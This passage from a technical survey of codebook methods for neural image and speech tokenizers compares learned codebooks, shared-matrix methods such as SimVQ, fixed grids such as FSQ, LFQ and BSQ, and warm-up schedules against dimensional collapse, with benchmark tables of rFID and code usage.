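Lu and colleagues therefore replace the matrix with TransVQ, a small transformer that treats every stored code as a token and has one attention layer followed by a two-layer network. The ordinary codebook loss trains the transformer while the base codes stay frozen. They say this map preserves the conditions for convergence to k-means, but their proof covers only codes that move freely. A transformer of fixed size also has too few weights for a large enough codebook, so TransVQ relaxes the restriction without removing it.

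The objection also assumes that the encoder is fixed. In a real network, the commitment loss pulls the encoder's outputs towards 1.8 and 3.6, and an encoder that can adjust without losing information ends up with no error either. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the restriction hurts performance.

### Pulling the neighbours directly

The same paper proposes a second method, NS-VQ, that has no shared map. It starts from the drift argument. Ideally, each unchosen code would copy the movement of the outputs it represents. Computing that movement exactly is impractical, so Lu and colleagues assume that it fades with distance as a Gaussian curve. They then replace the movement itself with a pull towards the current output, because this worked better in practice:

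$$\Delta e_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|z - e_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(z - e_j) \qquad \text{for every unchosen code } j.$$

The result resembles the leaky learning of the 1980s, with a leak that depends on distance. The setting $2\sigma^2$ starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% after each epoch. A code one unit from an output starts with a weight of 0.37, which drops to 0.06 after ten epochs and to 0.0003 after twenty. By then the method is almost the ordinary update, so the leak barely pulls codes away from the means of their own outputs. The drawback is that the schedule also has to be tuned. Lu and colleagues describe TransVQ as easier to tune but say it requires more computation.

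Vali, Bäckström and Solin (2026), in *DiVeQ*, connect codes to their neighbours in another way. Their space-filling variant joins successive codes in the list by straight lines. During training it assigns each output to a random point on one of these lines,

$$(1-\lambda)\,e_i + \lambda\,e_{i+1}, \qquad \lambda \text{ drawn evenly between 0 and 1},$$

and the reconstruction loss sends gradients to the codes at both ends. In the one-dimensional example from the section on drift, the output at 2.4 lies on the line between the live code at 1 and the stranded code at 4, so it pulls on both. Vali and colleagues report full usage without restarts or extra losses.

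### The comparison on celebrity photographs

Lu and colleagues compared their two methods with SimVQ and three older ones on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs. They varied the number and length of the codes. Their tables list the largest codebook size as 8912, possibly a misprint for 8,192. Each entry below gives rFID, with usage in brackets.

| Method | 3 numbers, 64 codes | 3 numbers, 1,024 codes | 3 numbers, 8912 codes | 64 numbers, 64 codes | 64 numbers, 1,024 codes | 64 numbers, 8912 codes |
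|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC | 24.10 (100%) | 18.48 (100%) | 17.57 (34%) | 24.41 (66%) | 25.77 (3%) | 26.00 (0%) |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 53.25 (100%) | 31.17 (40%) | 24.24 (60%) | 85.86 (82%) | 36.91 (57%) | 25.87 (28%) |
| VQGAN-EMA | 60.86 (100%) | 17.86 (100%) | 17.93 (100%) | 159.21 (100%) | 20.81 (100%) | 19.39 (100%) |
| SimVQ | 23.39 (100%) | 23.35 (100%) | 21.69 (100%) | 23.40 (100%) | 17.77 (100%) | 14.37 (100%) |
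| NS-VQ | 24.55 (100%) | 17.86 (100%) | 16.89 (100%) | 23.39 (100%) | 17.44 (100%) | 14.01 (100%) |
| TransVQ | 24.42 (100%) | 17.82 (100%) | 17.35 (100%) | 23.24 (100%) | 17.60 (100%) | 13.70 (100%) |

With 64 numbers per code and the largest codebook, VQGAN-FC's usage rounds to zero, meaning it used fewer than about 45 codes. SimVQ, NS-VQ and TransVQ used all their codes and had roughly half its rFID. With 1,024 or more codes, these three also improved as the codes got longer, while VQGAN-FC got worse.

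The table also tests the k-means objection. With three numbers per code, $W$ has only nine weights, and SimVQ's rFID improved by 1.7 points as the codebook grew from 64 codes to the largest size, while NS-VQ's improved by 7.7. With 64 numbers per code, $W$ has 4,096 weights, and SimVQ came within 0.7 points of the best method at every codebook size. With 64 codes of 64 numbers each, a random $C$ is almost certainly invertible, so $CW$ can form any codebook. The three methods were within 0.2 points of each other in that setting.

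A linear map therefore seems to hurt results a lot when codes have very few dimensions and little when they have many. A short ImageNet test in the same paper, also with three numbers per code and with four epochs of training per network, complicates this. TransVQ had the best rFID (0.432), but SimVQ (0.551) was slightly ahead of NS-VQ (0.561), which has no linear restriction. Zhu and colleagues used 128 numbers per code, where the linear restriction should matter least, and their results improved steadily up to 262,144 codes with no sign of levelling off.

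### NSVQ and the ImageNet comparison

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues published a separate method with an almost identical name, NSVQ. (Vali and Bäckström had already used the same abbreviation for an unrelated method in 2022.) It keeps free codes and pulls on the unchosen ones with a loss,

$$L_{NS} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq q_i} p_{ij}\,\|z_i - e_j\|^2, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\|z_i - e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|z_i - e_k\|^2/\tau)},$$

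where $N$ is the number of outputs, $d$ the code length, $q_i$ the chosen code and $\tau$ a temperature fixed at 0.35. Training treats the weights $p_{ij}$ as constants. Unlike the weights in NS-VQ, they depend on how a code's distance compares with the distances of all the others.

Training has three stages:

1. The encoder, decoder and codebook train together, with $L_{NS}$ and restarts switched on. This stage ends when the commitment loss has not reached a new low for ten epochs, around epoch 50 of 70 on ImageNet.
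2. The encoder freezes. For three epochs, the decoder and codebook adapt to it, without $L_{NS}$, restarts or the adversarial loss, which comes from VQGAN's second network.
3. The adversarial loss returns gradually, and the encoder stays frozen until the end.

On ImageNet, rFID was 2.24 without freezing the encoder. Freezing it and skipping the short middle stage worsened rFID to 2.59, while the full sequence improved it to 2.10.

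Lu and colleagues then compared NSVQ with the shared-map methods, using 65,536 codes. The first two result columns are for 128 × 128 pixel images. The last column gives the FID of images generated by a diffusion model trained on each tokenizer.

| Method | Usage | rFID | rFID at 256 by 256 pixels | FID of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-LC | 100% | 2.39 | 3.30 | 17.98 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 2.39 | 3.29 | 20.11 |
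| FVQ | 100% | 2.43 | 3.35 | not reported |
| SimVQ with $L_{NS}$ and freezing | 99.2% | 2.19 | not reported | not reported |
| NSVQ | 100% | 2.10 | 2.89 | 16.62 |

NSVQ has the lowest rFID, 2.10 against SimVQ's 2.39, and both networks use every code. Most of this 0.29-point gap comes from the training procedure, because SimVQ's rFID fell by 0.20 when Lu and colleagues trained it with the extra loss and the freezing schedule. The linear map can account for at most the remaining 0.09 points at 128 numbers per code, and restarts may explain some of that.

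The baseline results also warrant some caution. Zhu and colleagues reported an rFID of 2.24 for SimVQ at the same picture size, code length and codebook size, which would halve NSVQ's lead. FVQ is probably at a disadvantage because its design relies on lowering the learning rate, which Lu and colleagues kept constant for all methods. Its rFID of 3.35 at 256 by 256 pixels is far above the 1.30 that Chang and colleagues obtained with the same number of tokens and a quarter of the codes.

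NSVQ takes about 20% more time per epoch than SimVQ and uses 12% more memory, because every output affects the update of every code. SimVQ takes 1,055 seconds per epoch, compared with 1,048 for the ordinary update.

VQGAN-LC and SimVQ reconstruct pictures equally well, but VQGAN-LC did better at generation. VQGAN-LC, which uses CLIP features, scored 17.98 (lower is better), while SimVQ, which uses random vectors, scored 20.11, slightly worse than the ordinary VQGAN's 19.57. Pretrained features may therefore make the codes easier for a generator to model even though they don't improve reconstruction. Each score is based on only 5,000 generated pictures and one training run, so the difference between SimVQ and VQGAN could be noise.

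## Replacing the learned codebook with a fixed grid (from 2023)

Shared transformations and neighbour losses keep codes in use by making them follow the encoder. In 2023, two research groups instead fixed the codes in place. Their quantizers use the points of a regular grid as codes, so they store no codebook, and only the encoder and decoder learn.

### Rounding each coordinate

Finite scalar quantization, or FSQ, which Mentzer and colleagues introduced, treats each number in the encoder output separately:

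1. The encoder's last layer produces a short vector, usually of fewer than ten numbers.
2. A bounding function squeezes each number into a fixed range.
3. Rounding to the nearest integer leaves one of $L$ levels.

For an odd number of levels, the rule for one coordinate is

$$\hat z = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh(z)\big).$$

With five levels, an output of 0.8 becomes 2 tanh(0.8) = 1.33, which rounds to 1. Every output ends up as −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and even an output of 100 gives 2. For an even number of levels, the function also shifts the range, so eight levels run from −4 to 3.

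The number of codes is the product of the number of levels in each coordinate. Four coordinates with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 codes, close to the size of a learned codebook with 1,024. The straight-through estimator copies the gradient past the rounding step. FSQ needs no codebook loss, and Mentzer and colleagues also dropped the commitment loss, restarts and entropy penalty.

On ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, a learned codebook with an entropy penalty never used more than about 1,000 codes, however large it was, while the grid used more than 32,000 of about 64,000. At small codebook sizes, the learned codebook reconstructed the images slightly better. In a separate network for estimating depth from photographs, both quantizers used 99% of their codes and had almost the same error (0.468 for the learned codebook, 0.473 for the grid). But the learned codebook depended on replacing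 dead codes by splitting busy ones. Without this, its usage fell to 0.78% and its error rose to 0.490.

### Why grid points do not fall behind

In the one-dimensional example with codes at 1 and 4, the border between the codes moved from 2.5 to 2.85 after the second code's output was reassigned to the first. On a fixed grid the border would have stayed at 2.5, and the output, at 2.4, could have returned to the second code by moving 0.1. The reconstruction loss also pushes the encoder to move it back, because the decoder receives the same input for any two outputs that round to the same point.

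A grid point can still go unused if no encoder output rounds to it. If two coordinates with five levels each always have the same value, only 5 of the 25 combinations occur, even though every level of each coordinate is in use. Usage can also be uneven when the encoder's outputs are small relative to the grid spacing. If the levels are 0.5 apart and the outputs in a coordinate follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, about 80% of them round to 0. With four independent coordinates like that, one code accounts for about 40% of all tokens.

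Zhai and colleagues measured this unevenness as perplexity divided by the number of codes. For FSQ on photographs, it was 86% with 256 codes and 79% with 16,384. On recorded speech, the figures for the same two sizes were 9.6% and 1.5%, so the larger grid had a perplexity of about 244. They suspect that silence and quiet passages concentrate the encoder outputs in speech. On photographs with 1,024 codes, FSQ's figure rose early in training and then declined, even though its codes are fixed.

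Encoder outputs tend to have a bell-shaped distribution, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *iFSQ* that equal intervals therefore put too many outputs in the central levels. They attribute this to the bounding function, $\tanh(z)$, and replace it with $2\sigma(1.6z)-1$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The new function turns a standard Gaussian into a nearly uniform distribution, and this one-line change improved all three of their measures of reconstruction quality.

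More even use of the levels is unlikely to be the reason. The new function equals $\tanh(0.8z)$, so it only shrinks the input by a fifth, which the encoder's last layer could already do. Rounding also gives the two outermost levels intervals half as wide as the others, so uniformly distributed values don't fill the levels equally. For a standard Gaussian and five levels, the original function gives shares of about 17%, 23%, 20%, 23% and 17%, and the replacement gives 11%, 26%, 25%, 26% and 11%.

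### Eighteen signs

*Language Model Beats Diffusion* went down to two levels per coordinate. Its lookup-free quantization, or LFQ, keeps only the sign of each number and reads the signs as a binary index:

$$\text{index} = \sum_{i=1}^{\log_2 K} 2^{\,i-1}\,\mathbb{1}\{z_i > 0\}.$$

Three outputs with signs +, − and + give code number 1 + 4 = 5. Eighteen signs give $2^{18}$ = 262,144 codes, and finding the right one takes 18 comparisons with zero instead of 262,144 distance calculations. A generator that uses these tokens can predict two groups of nine signs, with 512 possibilities each, instead of choosing among all the codes at once.

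In the paper's experiments, enlarging a learned codebook improved reconstruction but eventually made generated pictures worse. With LFQ, reconstruction and generation both kept improving as the codebook grew. Replacing the learned codebook lowered the tokenizer's rFID only from 2.65 to 2.48, and increasing the number of codes then lowered it to 1.34.

LFQ depends on the entropy penalty because a sign can easily get stuck. If a coordinate is positive for every input, its bit never changes and half the codebook is unused. Ten stuck signs out of 18 would leave 256 codes. The commitment loss makes a stuck sign harder to change, since it pulls each number towards +1 or −1, away from the border at zero. By contrast, a coordinate with five levels has borders on both sides of most levels, and a small movement is enough to change the level. The penalty's second term pushes each sign towards being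 positive about half the time. This fits Zeng and Shi's test, in which a sign-based grid left almost all its codes unused without the penalty.

### Signs on a sphere

Binary spherical quantization (BSQ) adds a scaling step to LFQ. It projects the encoder output to $L$ numbers, scales that vector to length 1 and then takes the signs, so every code is a vector of $\pm 1/\sqrt{L}$. The scaled vector is never more than $\sqrt{2 - 2/\sqrt{L}}$ from its code, or about 1.24 for 18 signs, whereas an LFQ output can grow far beyond ±1 and so lie any distance from its code.

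In *Image and Video Tokenization with Binary Spherical Quantization*, Zhao, Xiong and Krähenbühl (2024) found that removing the scaling from a transformer-based tokenizer with 18 signs cut code usage from 93.8% to 0.6% and raised rFID from 2.66 to 30.7. LFQ had worked well with convolutional networks, so the encoder's design also affects how much of a grid stays in use.

They then removed one loss at a time from a BSQ network:

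| Losses | Usage | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.6% | 2.95 |
| No commitment loss | 93.8% | 2.83 |
| No reward for confident choices | 78.3% | 2.44 |
| No reward for even use | 13.3% | 13.8 |
| No perceptual loss | 6.9% | 19.2 |

Removing the commitment loss doubled usage, as expected if that loss keeps signs from changing. Usage collapsed without the perceptual loss, which compares pictures by the features a trained network extracts from them, even though that loss does not involve the codebook. So on a fixed grid, the encoder's whole training objective determines which codes it uses.

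### Training without any codebook

VP-VAE, the method of Zhai and colleagues, removes the codebook from training but does not impose a grid. To a decoder, quantization looks like a small displacement of each vector, so they train the decoder on displaced vectors and build the codebook afterwards. During training, the method treats each encoder output $z$ as follows:

1. Project $z$ to a few dimensions (three to five in the experiments) and keep a queue $S$ of recent outputs.
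2. Estimate how large a cell around $z$ would be. With $K$ codes planned, a cell should hold about $|S|/K$ of the queued vectors, so the radius is proportional to the distance from $z$ to its neighbour of that rank. For a queue of 10,240 and 1,024 codes, this is the tenth-nearest neighbour.
3. Draw a random point $z'$ within that radius.
4. Move $z$ to $z'$ with a probability that depends on how crowded the two places are, and otherwise leave it where it is.

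The probability in the last step is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{D_k(z)\,D_M(z)}{D_k(z')\,D_M(z')}\right)^d\right),$$

where $D_k$ and $D_M$ are the distances to the $k$-th and $M$-th nearest neighbours in the queue, $M$ is the rank from step 2 and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If both distances are 20% longer at $z'$ and $d$ is 3, the move happens a third of the time. The test keeps displaced vectors in regions where real outputs occur. A random point too far from $z$ for the reverse move to be possible is always rejected.

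After training, k-means on the encoder outputs produces the codebook. The encoder no longer changes, so this is the fixed-data problem that LBG was designed for, and drift can't cause dead codes. However, the method requires a neighbour search at every training step.

The acceptance test adds little. Without it, the signal-to-noise ratio on photographs fell from 23.89 to 23.81 decibels, and perplexity fell from 81% to 75% of the number of codes.

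Zhai and colleagues also derived a simpler grid method, finite scalar perturbation (FSP), for outputs that are roughly uniform between 0 and 1. It divides the range into $L$ equal intervals, with a level at the middle of each. Five FSP levels are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while five FSQ levels would be at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For uniform outputs, all five FSP levels are equally frequent and the squared error is 36% lower than with FSQ. In training, FSP displaces the vectors half the time and quantizes them the other half.

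### Grids against learned codebooks

The same paper compares these methods with SimVQ, which updates all its codes through one shared matrix. The results below are for 16,384 codes. Perplexity is shown as a share of the number of codes, and speech quality is measured with a standard score, where higher is better.

| Method | Photographs: signal-to-noise ratio | Photographs: perplexity | Speech: quality | Speech: perplexity |
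|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimVQ | 25.24 dB | 83% | 1.25 | 0.01% |
| FSQ | 24.58 dB | 79% | 2.44 | 1.5% |
| FSP | 25.17 dB | 71% | 2.57 | 2.1% |
| VP-VAE | 25.20 dB | 80% | 2.58 | 4.6% |

On photographs, the learned codebook did slightly better than the alternatives. FSP rebuilt the pictures better than FSQ, even though it used its codes less evenly. On speech, SimVQ collapsed almost completely. But Zhu and colleagues reported that SimVQ used 95% of 262,144 codes in a different speech codec, so the codec or its training settings probably contributed to the collapse. The grids were the safer choice here, since FSQ worked on both kinds of data without special treatment.

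Every network in this comparison had its own encoder. Fang and colleagues removed that difference in their rate-distortion analysis of vector, product and scalar quantization. They argue that a fair test needs the same number of tokens and codes, and also identical encoder outputs, because doubling the scale of the outputs quadruples the lowest possible squared error.

The three methods are nested. A grid is a product quantizer whose chunks are single numbers, and a product quantizer is a codebook whose codes must form all combinations of the chunks. A free codebook of the same size can copy either arrangement, so the best one has an error at least as low as the best of the others. For the least favourable data, the advantage is at most a constant factor. It can be much larger when the data occupies fewer dimensions than the vectors have. If two coordinates are always equal, all outputs lie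 on a diagonal line. A 5 by 5 grid has only five points on that line, while 25 free codes can all lie on it, five times closer together, which cuts the squared error to about a twenty-fifth.

They again trained different quantizers on the outputs of VAR's frozen encoder, then let the decoder adapt to each. This experiment used ImageNet, with 512 tokens per image and 65,536 codes or combinations.

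| Quantizer | Usage | Squared error | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free codebook, ordinary update | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |
| Free codebook, EMA update | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| Free codebook, MMD loss | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
| Two chunks, EMA update | 100% | 0.209 | 0.93 |
| FSQ | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| LFQ | 29.8% | 0.279 | 1.30 |
| BSQ | 100% | 0.231 | 1.07 |

The best methods from each family ranked in the order the theory predicts at every codebook size tested. FSQ used all its codes but did worse than an EMA codebook with a third of its codes unused. A fixed grid is far better than a learned codebook that has collapsed, which explains why early comparisons favoured grids.

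This test is hard for grids because the encoder is frozen. Mentzer and colleagues expected a grid to work because the encoder and decoder can learn to fit the data to it during training. The test therefore compares the quantizers alone, not what a whole network can achieve with each. The best free codebook also uses a loss that Fang's group proposed.

Neural network weights are another case with no encoder to adapt. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) compressed the weights of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to two bits each, after a rotation that makes them nearly Gaussian. The error was 0.118 with the best scalar quantizer and 0.080, about a third lower, with a codebook of eight-number codes. With a trainable encoder, the results are mixed. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) found that SimVQ gave a better balance of accuracy and bandwidth than FSQ in a system where several machines share what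 their sensors detect. Lin and colleagues found that fixed grids did better than a learned codebook for image generation. With four numbers per token, a LlamaGen generator had an FID of 33.90 with a learned codebook of 16,384 codes, 32.48 with FSQ and 31.09 with their modified grid, although both grids had only 625 codes. A finer grid with 17 levels per coordinate improved the FID to 28.07, but at 65 levels it worsened to 32.60. Lin and colleagues suggest that a generator has to grow with the codebook to predict that many codes.

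### Reading an index

In a learned codebook, the index is an arbitrary label and the code behind it is a vector with its own position. Codes 571 and 572 need have nothing in common. On a grid, the index records a level for each coordinate. With levels 8, 5, 5 and 5, the reference code of Mentzer and colleagues computes it as

$$\text{index} = q_1 + 8q_2 + 40q_3 + 200q_4,$$

where each $q$ counts levels from zero. Index 571 is the combination (3, 1, 4, 2), and 572 is its neighbour (4, 1, 4, 2). But 7 and 8 are (7, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), at opposite ends of the first coordinate, so anyone studying the codes has to unpack the index before comparing them.

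The grid has 1,000 codes but only 23 levels across all its coordinates, and 125 codes share each level of the first coordinate. If each coordinate stood for one property of the input, describing the 23 levels would be enough to interpret the whole codebook. An unused grid point is a combination of levels that the encoder does not produce for the sample, whereas a dead code in a learned codebook may only lie in a region that the encoder outputs have moved away from.

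However, FSQ's training does not require a coordinate to represent a single property. Mentzer and colleagues repeated one code at every position, decoded the result, and found no evidence that a code represents a fixed visual concept, either in FSQ or in a learned codebook. A code's appearance in the decoded image depends on the surrounding codes and the decoder.

Some researchers have used grids to encourage this separation. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) gives each coordinate its own small set of learned values, trained with the VQ-VAE's codebook and commitment losses. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), quantizing single numbers balanced reconstruction and separation better than quantizing vectors. That comparison used Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes that vary in a few known properties such as colour and shape, so it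 is weak evidence about photographs or the internal state of a language model.

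## Full use without better reconstruction (2025–2026)

Restarts, shared matrices and fixed grids can each bring nearly every code into use, and by 2026 high usage no longer distinguished good tokenizers from poor ones. For *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with the same budget and 256 tokens per image. Seven of them used 100% of about 65,000 codes, but their rFID ranged from 2.10 for NSVQ to 2.88 for the sign-based grid, LFQ. Factorized lookup with eight numbers per code had an rFID of 2.63. The 64-code EMA codebook that had an rFID of 159 on celebrity photographs was also fully used.

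Usage and perplexity limit how many bits a token can carry, but don't measure what information those bits contain. Suppose each image patch consists of two independent numbers, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the codebook has 16 codes. If the codes form a 4 by 4 grid, the average squared error is 0.010. If they lie in a row that covers only the first number, with the second fixed at 0.5, the error is 0.084, eight times as high. Both codebooks have 100% usage and a perplexity of 16. The row uses all four bits to encode the first number, so neighbouring codes are nearly redundant. Even with a million codes in the row, the error would stay above 0.083, the variance of the second number.

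### Quantization error as the target

In their work on distributional matching, Fang and colleagues argue that training should aim for low quantization error instead of high usage. They prove part of the case in their later rate-distortion analysis, showing that a codebook with the lowest possible error uses every code, provided that the data is too varied for $K$ codes to represent exactly. An idle code could always split some cell and lower the error. But a codebook can use every code without having the lowest possible error, as in the row of 16 codes.

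Across 13 quantizers tested on VAR's frozen encoder, the rank correlation with rFID was 0.996 for quantization error and −0.540 for codebook usage. Usage predicted rFID less well partly because it was near its maximum for most of them. Eight of the 13 used more than 99% of their codes, but their rFID ranged from 0.86 to 1.23.

This result depends on the frozen encoder. An encoder that is still training can lower the quantization error by leaving information out. If it sends only the first of the two numbers, the row of 16 codes has an error of 0.0003 in the encoder's space, about a thirtieth of the grid's error, but the decoder never receives the second number. Quantization error is therefore a good target only when the encoder outputs are fixed.

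### Counting the dimensions in use

Many trained encoders do seem to leave directions out. Researchers call this dimensional collapse: the encoder outputs, the codes or both occupy only a few of the available dimensions. To measure it, they collect many encoder outputs and compute the variance along each principal direction, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, from a team led at MIT, defines the effective dimension as the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the variance:

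$$d_{\text{eff}} = \min\Big\{m : \frac{\sum_{i\le m}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \ge 0.99\Big\}.$$

If five directions hold 60%, 25%, 10%, 4.5% and 0.5% of the variance, the effective dimension is 4. The effective dimension of the codes can be calculated the same way. This measures spread rather than information, and a decoder could in principle amplify the last 0.5%. But nearest-neighbour lookup mostly ignores directions with so little spread, so the measure suits quantized networks.

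Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* that networks with high-dimensional code vectors typically compress their representations into 4 to 10 dimensions, or 1 to 2% of those available. WavTokenizer used all 4,096 of its codes even though its vectors varied in only about 4 dimensions.

### The rising water level

The MIT-led team explains the collapse with a simplified model. The encoder and decoder are linear, the data is Gaussian, and an ideal channel that passes at most $R = \log_2 K$ bits per vector replaces the codebook.

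1. Without a quantizer, the autoencoder learns the directions of the data in order of variance. A direction with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as long.
2. The channel divides its $R$ bits among the directions. A direction in which the encoder outputs have variance $\lambda_j$ gets $\tfrac12\log_2(\lambda_j/D)$ bits if $\lambda_j$ is above a threshold $D$, the "water level", and none if it is below. The level adjusts so that the bits add up to $R$.
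3. The decoder receives zero for every direction below the level. As the stronger directions grow, the level rises and can cover more of the weak ones.
4. In a covered direction, the straight-through gradient pushes the encoder to produce more variation, and the commitment loss pulls its output towards zero. When the commitment weight $\beta$ is 1, the two cancel and the direction stays lost.

Suppose the data has variances of 16, 4 and 1 in three directions and the channel carries 4 bits. If the quantizer starts when the encoder has fully learned the first two directions but has reached a variance of only 0.1 in the third, the level (the error in each direction that gets bits) is 0.5. The third direction's variance is below that level, so it gets no bits, and the total error is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. If the encoder had learned all three directions, the level would be 0.63 and the total error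 1.89.

The team's theorem gives a lower bound on the final reconstruction loss in this model,

$$L \;\ge\; m\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2\Big)^{1/m} 2^{-2R/m} + \sum_{j>m}\sigma_j^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the data in direction $i$ and $m$ is the largest number of directions that can survive when the quantizer starts. The first term shrinks as the codebook grows. The second, which is the full variance of the lost directions, does not.

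The floor is not completely fixed, because $m$ can increase with $R$. In a simulation with 64 directions, the effective dimension was 3, 4 and 5 at 10, 14 and 18 bits. The exact cancellation also requires $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the value in the original VQ-VAE, the same equations allow the encoder's output in a covered direction to grow by a factor of up to four, which could lift some directions back above the level. A VQGAN with restarts and no commitment loss did recover its dimensions, but its final loss was worse.

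### Training without the quantizer first

If early quantization causes the loss of directions, delaying it should help. The MIT-led team first trains the encoder and decoder as a plain autoencoder, then adds a codebook with k-means initialization, EMA updates and restarts. They tested this on VQGAN with 20,000 ImageNet photographs and 100,000 training steps, including the warm-up. The small training set and the absence of an adversarial loss probably explain why rFID is high throughout.

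| Training | 16,384 codes: usage | Codebook dimension | rFID | 65,536 codes: usage | Codebook dimension | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 8.0% | 2 | 81.0 | 2.2% | 2 | 83.6 |
| K-means start, EMA and restarts | 99.9% | 3 | 69.7 | 47.0% | 5 | 67.9 |
| Same, after 1,000 warm-up steps | 100% | 4 | 61.9 | 98.4% | 5 | 52.6 |
| Same, after 5,000 | 100% | 7 | 51.4 | 98.5% | 7 | 47.4 |
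| Same, after 20,000 | 99.8% | 13 | 52.6 | 97.6% | 14 | 47.4 |
| Same, after 40,000 | 99.8% | 17 | 50.6 | 97.0% | 18 | 43.9 |

With 16,384 codes, restarts filled the codebook but added only one dimension, so the revived codes landed in the same narrow space as the others. Warm-up improved rFID at every codebook size, but the gain was only loosely related to the dimension. With 65,536 codes, the first 1,000 warm-up steps doubled usage and lowered rFID by 15 points but left the dimension at 5. With 16,384 codes, 7 dimensions did almost as well as 17.

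The speech results are similar. The team trained WavTokenizer for 100 epochs on LibriTTS, a collection of read speech, with and without a 43-epoch warm-up. PESQ is a standard speech-quality score (higher is better).

| Codes | Usage without and with warm-up | Codebook dimension | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100%, 100% | 4, 11 | 2.34, 2.28 |
| 8,192 | 16.9%, 100% | 4, 17 | 2.18, 2.43 |
| 16,384 | 8.4%, 100% | 4, 19 | 2.21, 2.51 |

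In the two larger codebooks, warm-up raised both usage and dimension, so the improvement can't be credited to dimension alone. With 4,096 codes, where both networks used every code, seven extra dimensions slightly lowered PESQ, although the error in the sound's spectrum also fell. The team's explanation is that four dimensions are enough for a codebook of that size, which is reasonable because 4,096 codes provide eight levels per axis in 4 dimensions but only about two in 11.

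The model can also help decide when to add the quantizer. During warm-up, one can compute the variances of the encoder outputs, apply the water-level formula at $\log_2 K$ bits and count the directions whose variance is above the level. In the VQGAN runs, this count was a fairly tight upper limit on the codebook's final dimension. The team recommends adding the quantizer once the effective dimension levels off, which took about 20,000 steps.

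### Whether more dimensions help

Zhang and colleagues found that networks drift towards a low-dimensional state by themselves and that forcing them to use more dimensions, for example with a penalty on low rank, could make results worse. Their method, Divide-and-Conquer VQ, splits the space into several low-dimensional parts and quantizes each one separately, much like product quantization. It improved reconstruction on several image datasets. However, if every part keeps a full-sized codebook, each position also gets more bits, which would improve reconstruction anyway.

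Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DimVQ*, do use a penalty, an extra loss on the codebook that encourages each dimension to carry distinct information. The codes they measured had a much lower effective rank (another count of the dimensions in use) than continuous representations, and like the MIT-led team, they blame the quantizer for suppressing low-variance directions. They report better reconstruction and better generated images when they add this loss to several existing training methods. The released networks add it to SimVQ, the 2024 method whose shared matrix lost rank during training, and have 65,536 or 262,144 codes of 128 numbers each.

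Differences between the interventions could explain much of the disagreement. With warm-up, the reconstruction loss determines which directions grow, and they remain unequal in strength, so the important ones still get most of the bits. A rank penalty rewards spread regardless of whether it is useful, so an encoder can satisfy it by amplifying noise. Spreading the bits evenly over more directions also increases the error. If a token carries 14 bits and all directions are equally strong, the best possible quantizer loses 0.8% of the variance with 4 directions, 14% with 10 and 36% with 19.

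*DimVQ* is harder to reconcile with the 2025 result because its loss also directly rewards spread. A codebook with the lowest error should have a lower rank than the encoder outputs. In the three-direction example, the ideal codes have variances of 15.5, 3.5 and 0, so pushing them into the third direction would raise the error if the encoder were fixed. While the encoder is training, however, codes that vary in a lost direction let the decoder learn from that direction, which may restore it.

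Codebook size probably matters too, because more bits can support more dimensions. The released *DimVQ* networks have 16 or 18 bits per token, while the warm-up result for 4,096 codes fits the view that a few dimensions are enough for a small codebook. The success of short codes is consistent with the warm-up results. When Reyhanian and Wiskott cut their codes from 64 numbers to 16 and added more codes, both of their networks improved, but a limit of 16 numbers hardly constrains a network that uses four dimensions. These explanations remain inferences, because the warm-up experiments did not include a rank penalty for comparison.

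### Why not run k-means at the end?

Łańcucki and colleagues had already delayed quantization in 2020 to stabilise training. *Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization* (2024) trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs without the quantizer, then for 150 more with it. Zhao, Zou and colleagues proposed the same schedule, which they called "deferred quantization", in *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026), shortly before the MIT-led team's paper appeared.

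In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues ask why one shouldn't train an ordinary autoencoder to the end, freeze the encoder and run k-means once on its outputs. This would take less compute, and encoder drift could not cause dead codes. They suggest that the quantizer may be needed during training to stop the autoencoder from copying its input, but they know of no study that tests this. Their explanation is plausible for their own network with 64 numbers per code. It turns an image of 196,608 numbers into 4,096 vectors, or 262,144 numbers in total, so the encoder could pass the image through unchanged. With three numbers per code, the encoder's output would be too small to hold an exact copy.

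Lu and colleagues give another reason in *NSVQ*. The commitment loss draws encoder outputs towards the codes, but an encoder frozen from the start can't respond to it, so its outputs may never form groups that a codebook can represent well. K-means also has no information about which differences matter to the decoder, so it places codes along high-variance directions even if the decoder depends on fine detail in a low-variance one.

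Several groups have nevertheless converted trained continuous networks into quantized ones. *Quantize-then-Rectify* (2025) freezes a pretrained variational autoencoder (VAE) and trains a quantizer and a small correcting network. The conversion works as long as the quantization error stays below the noise level the VAE can tolerate. *A Generative-First Neural Audio Autoencoder* (2026) adds a chain of codebooks to a trained continuous network without retraining the rest, because training with codebooks from the start can be brittle at very low bitrates.

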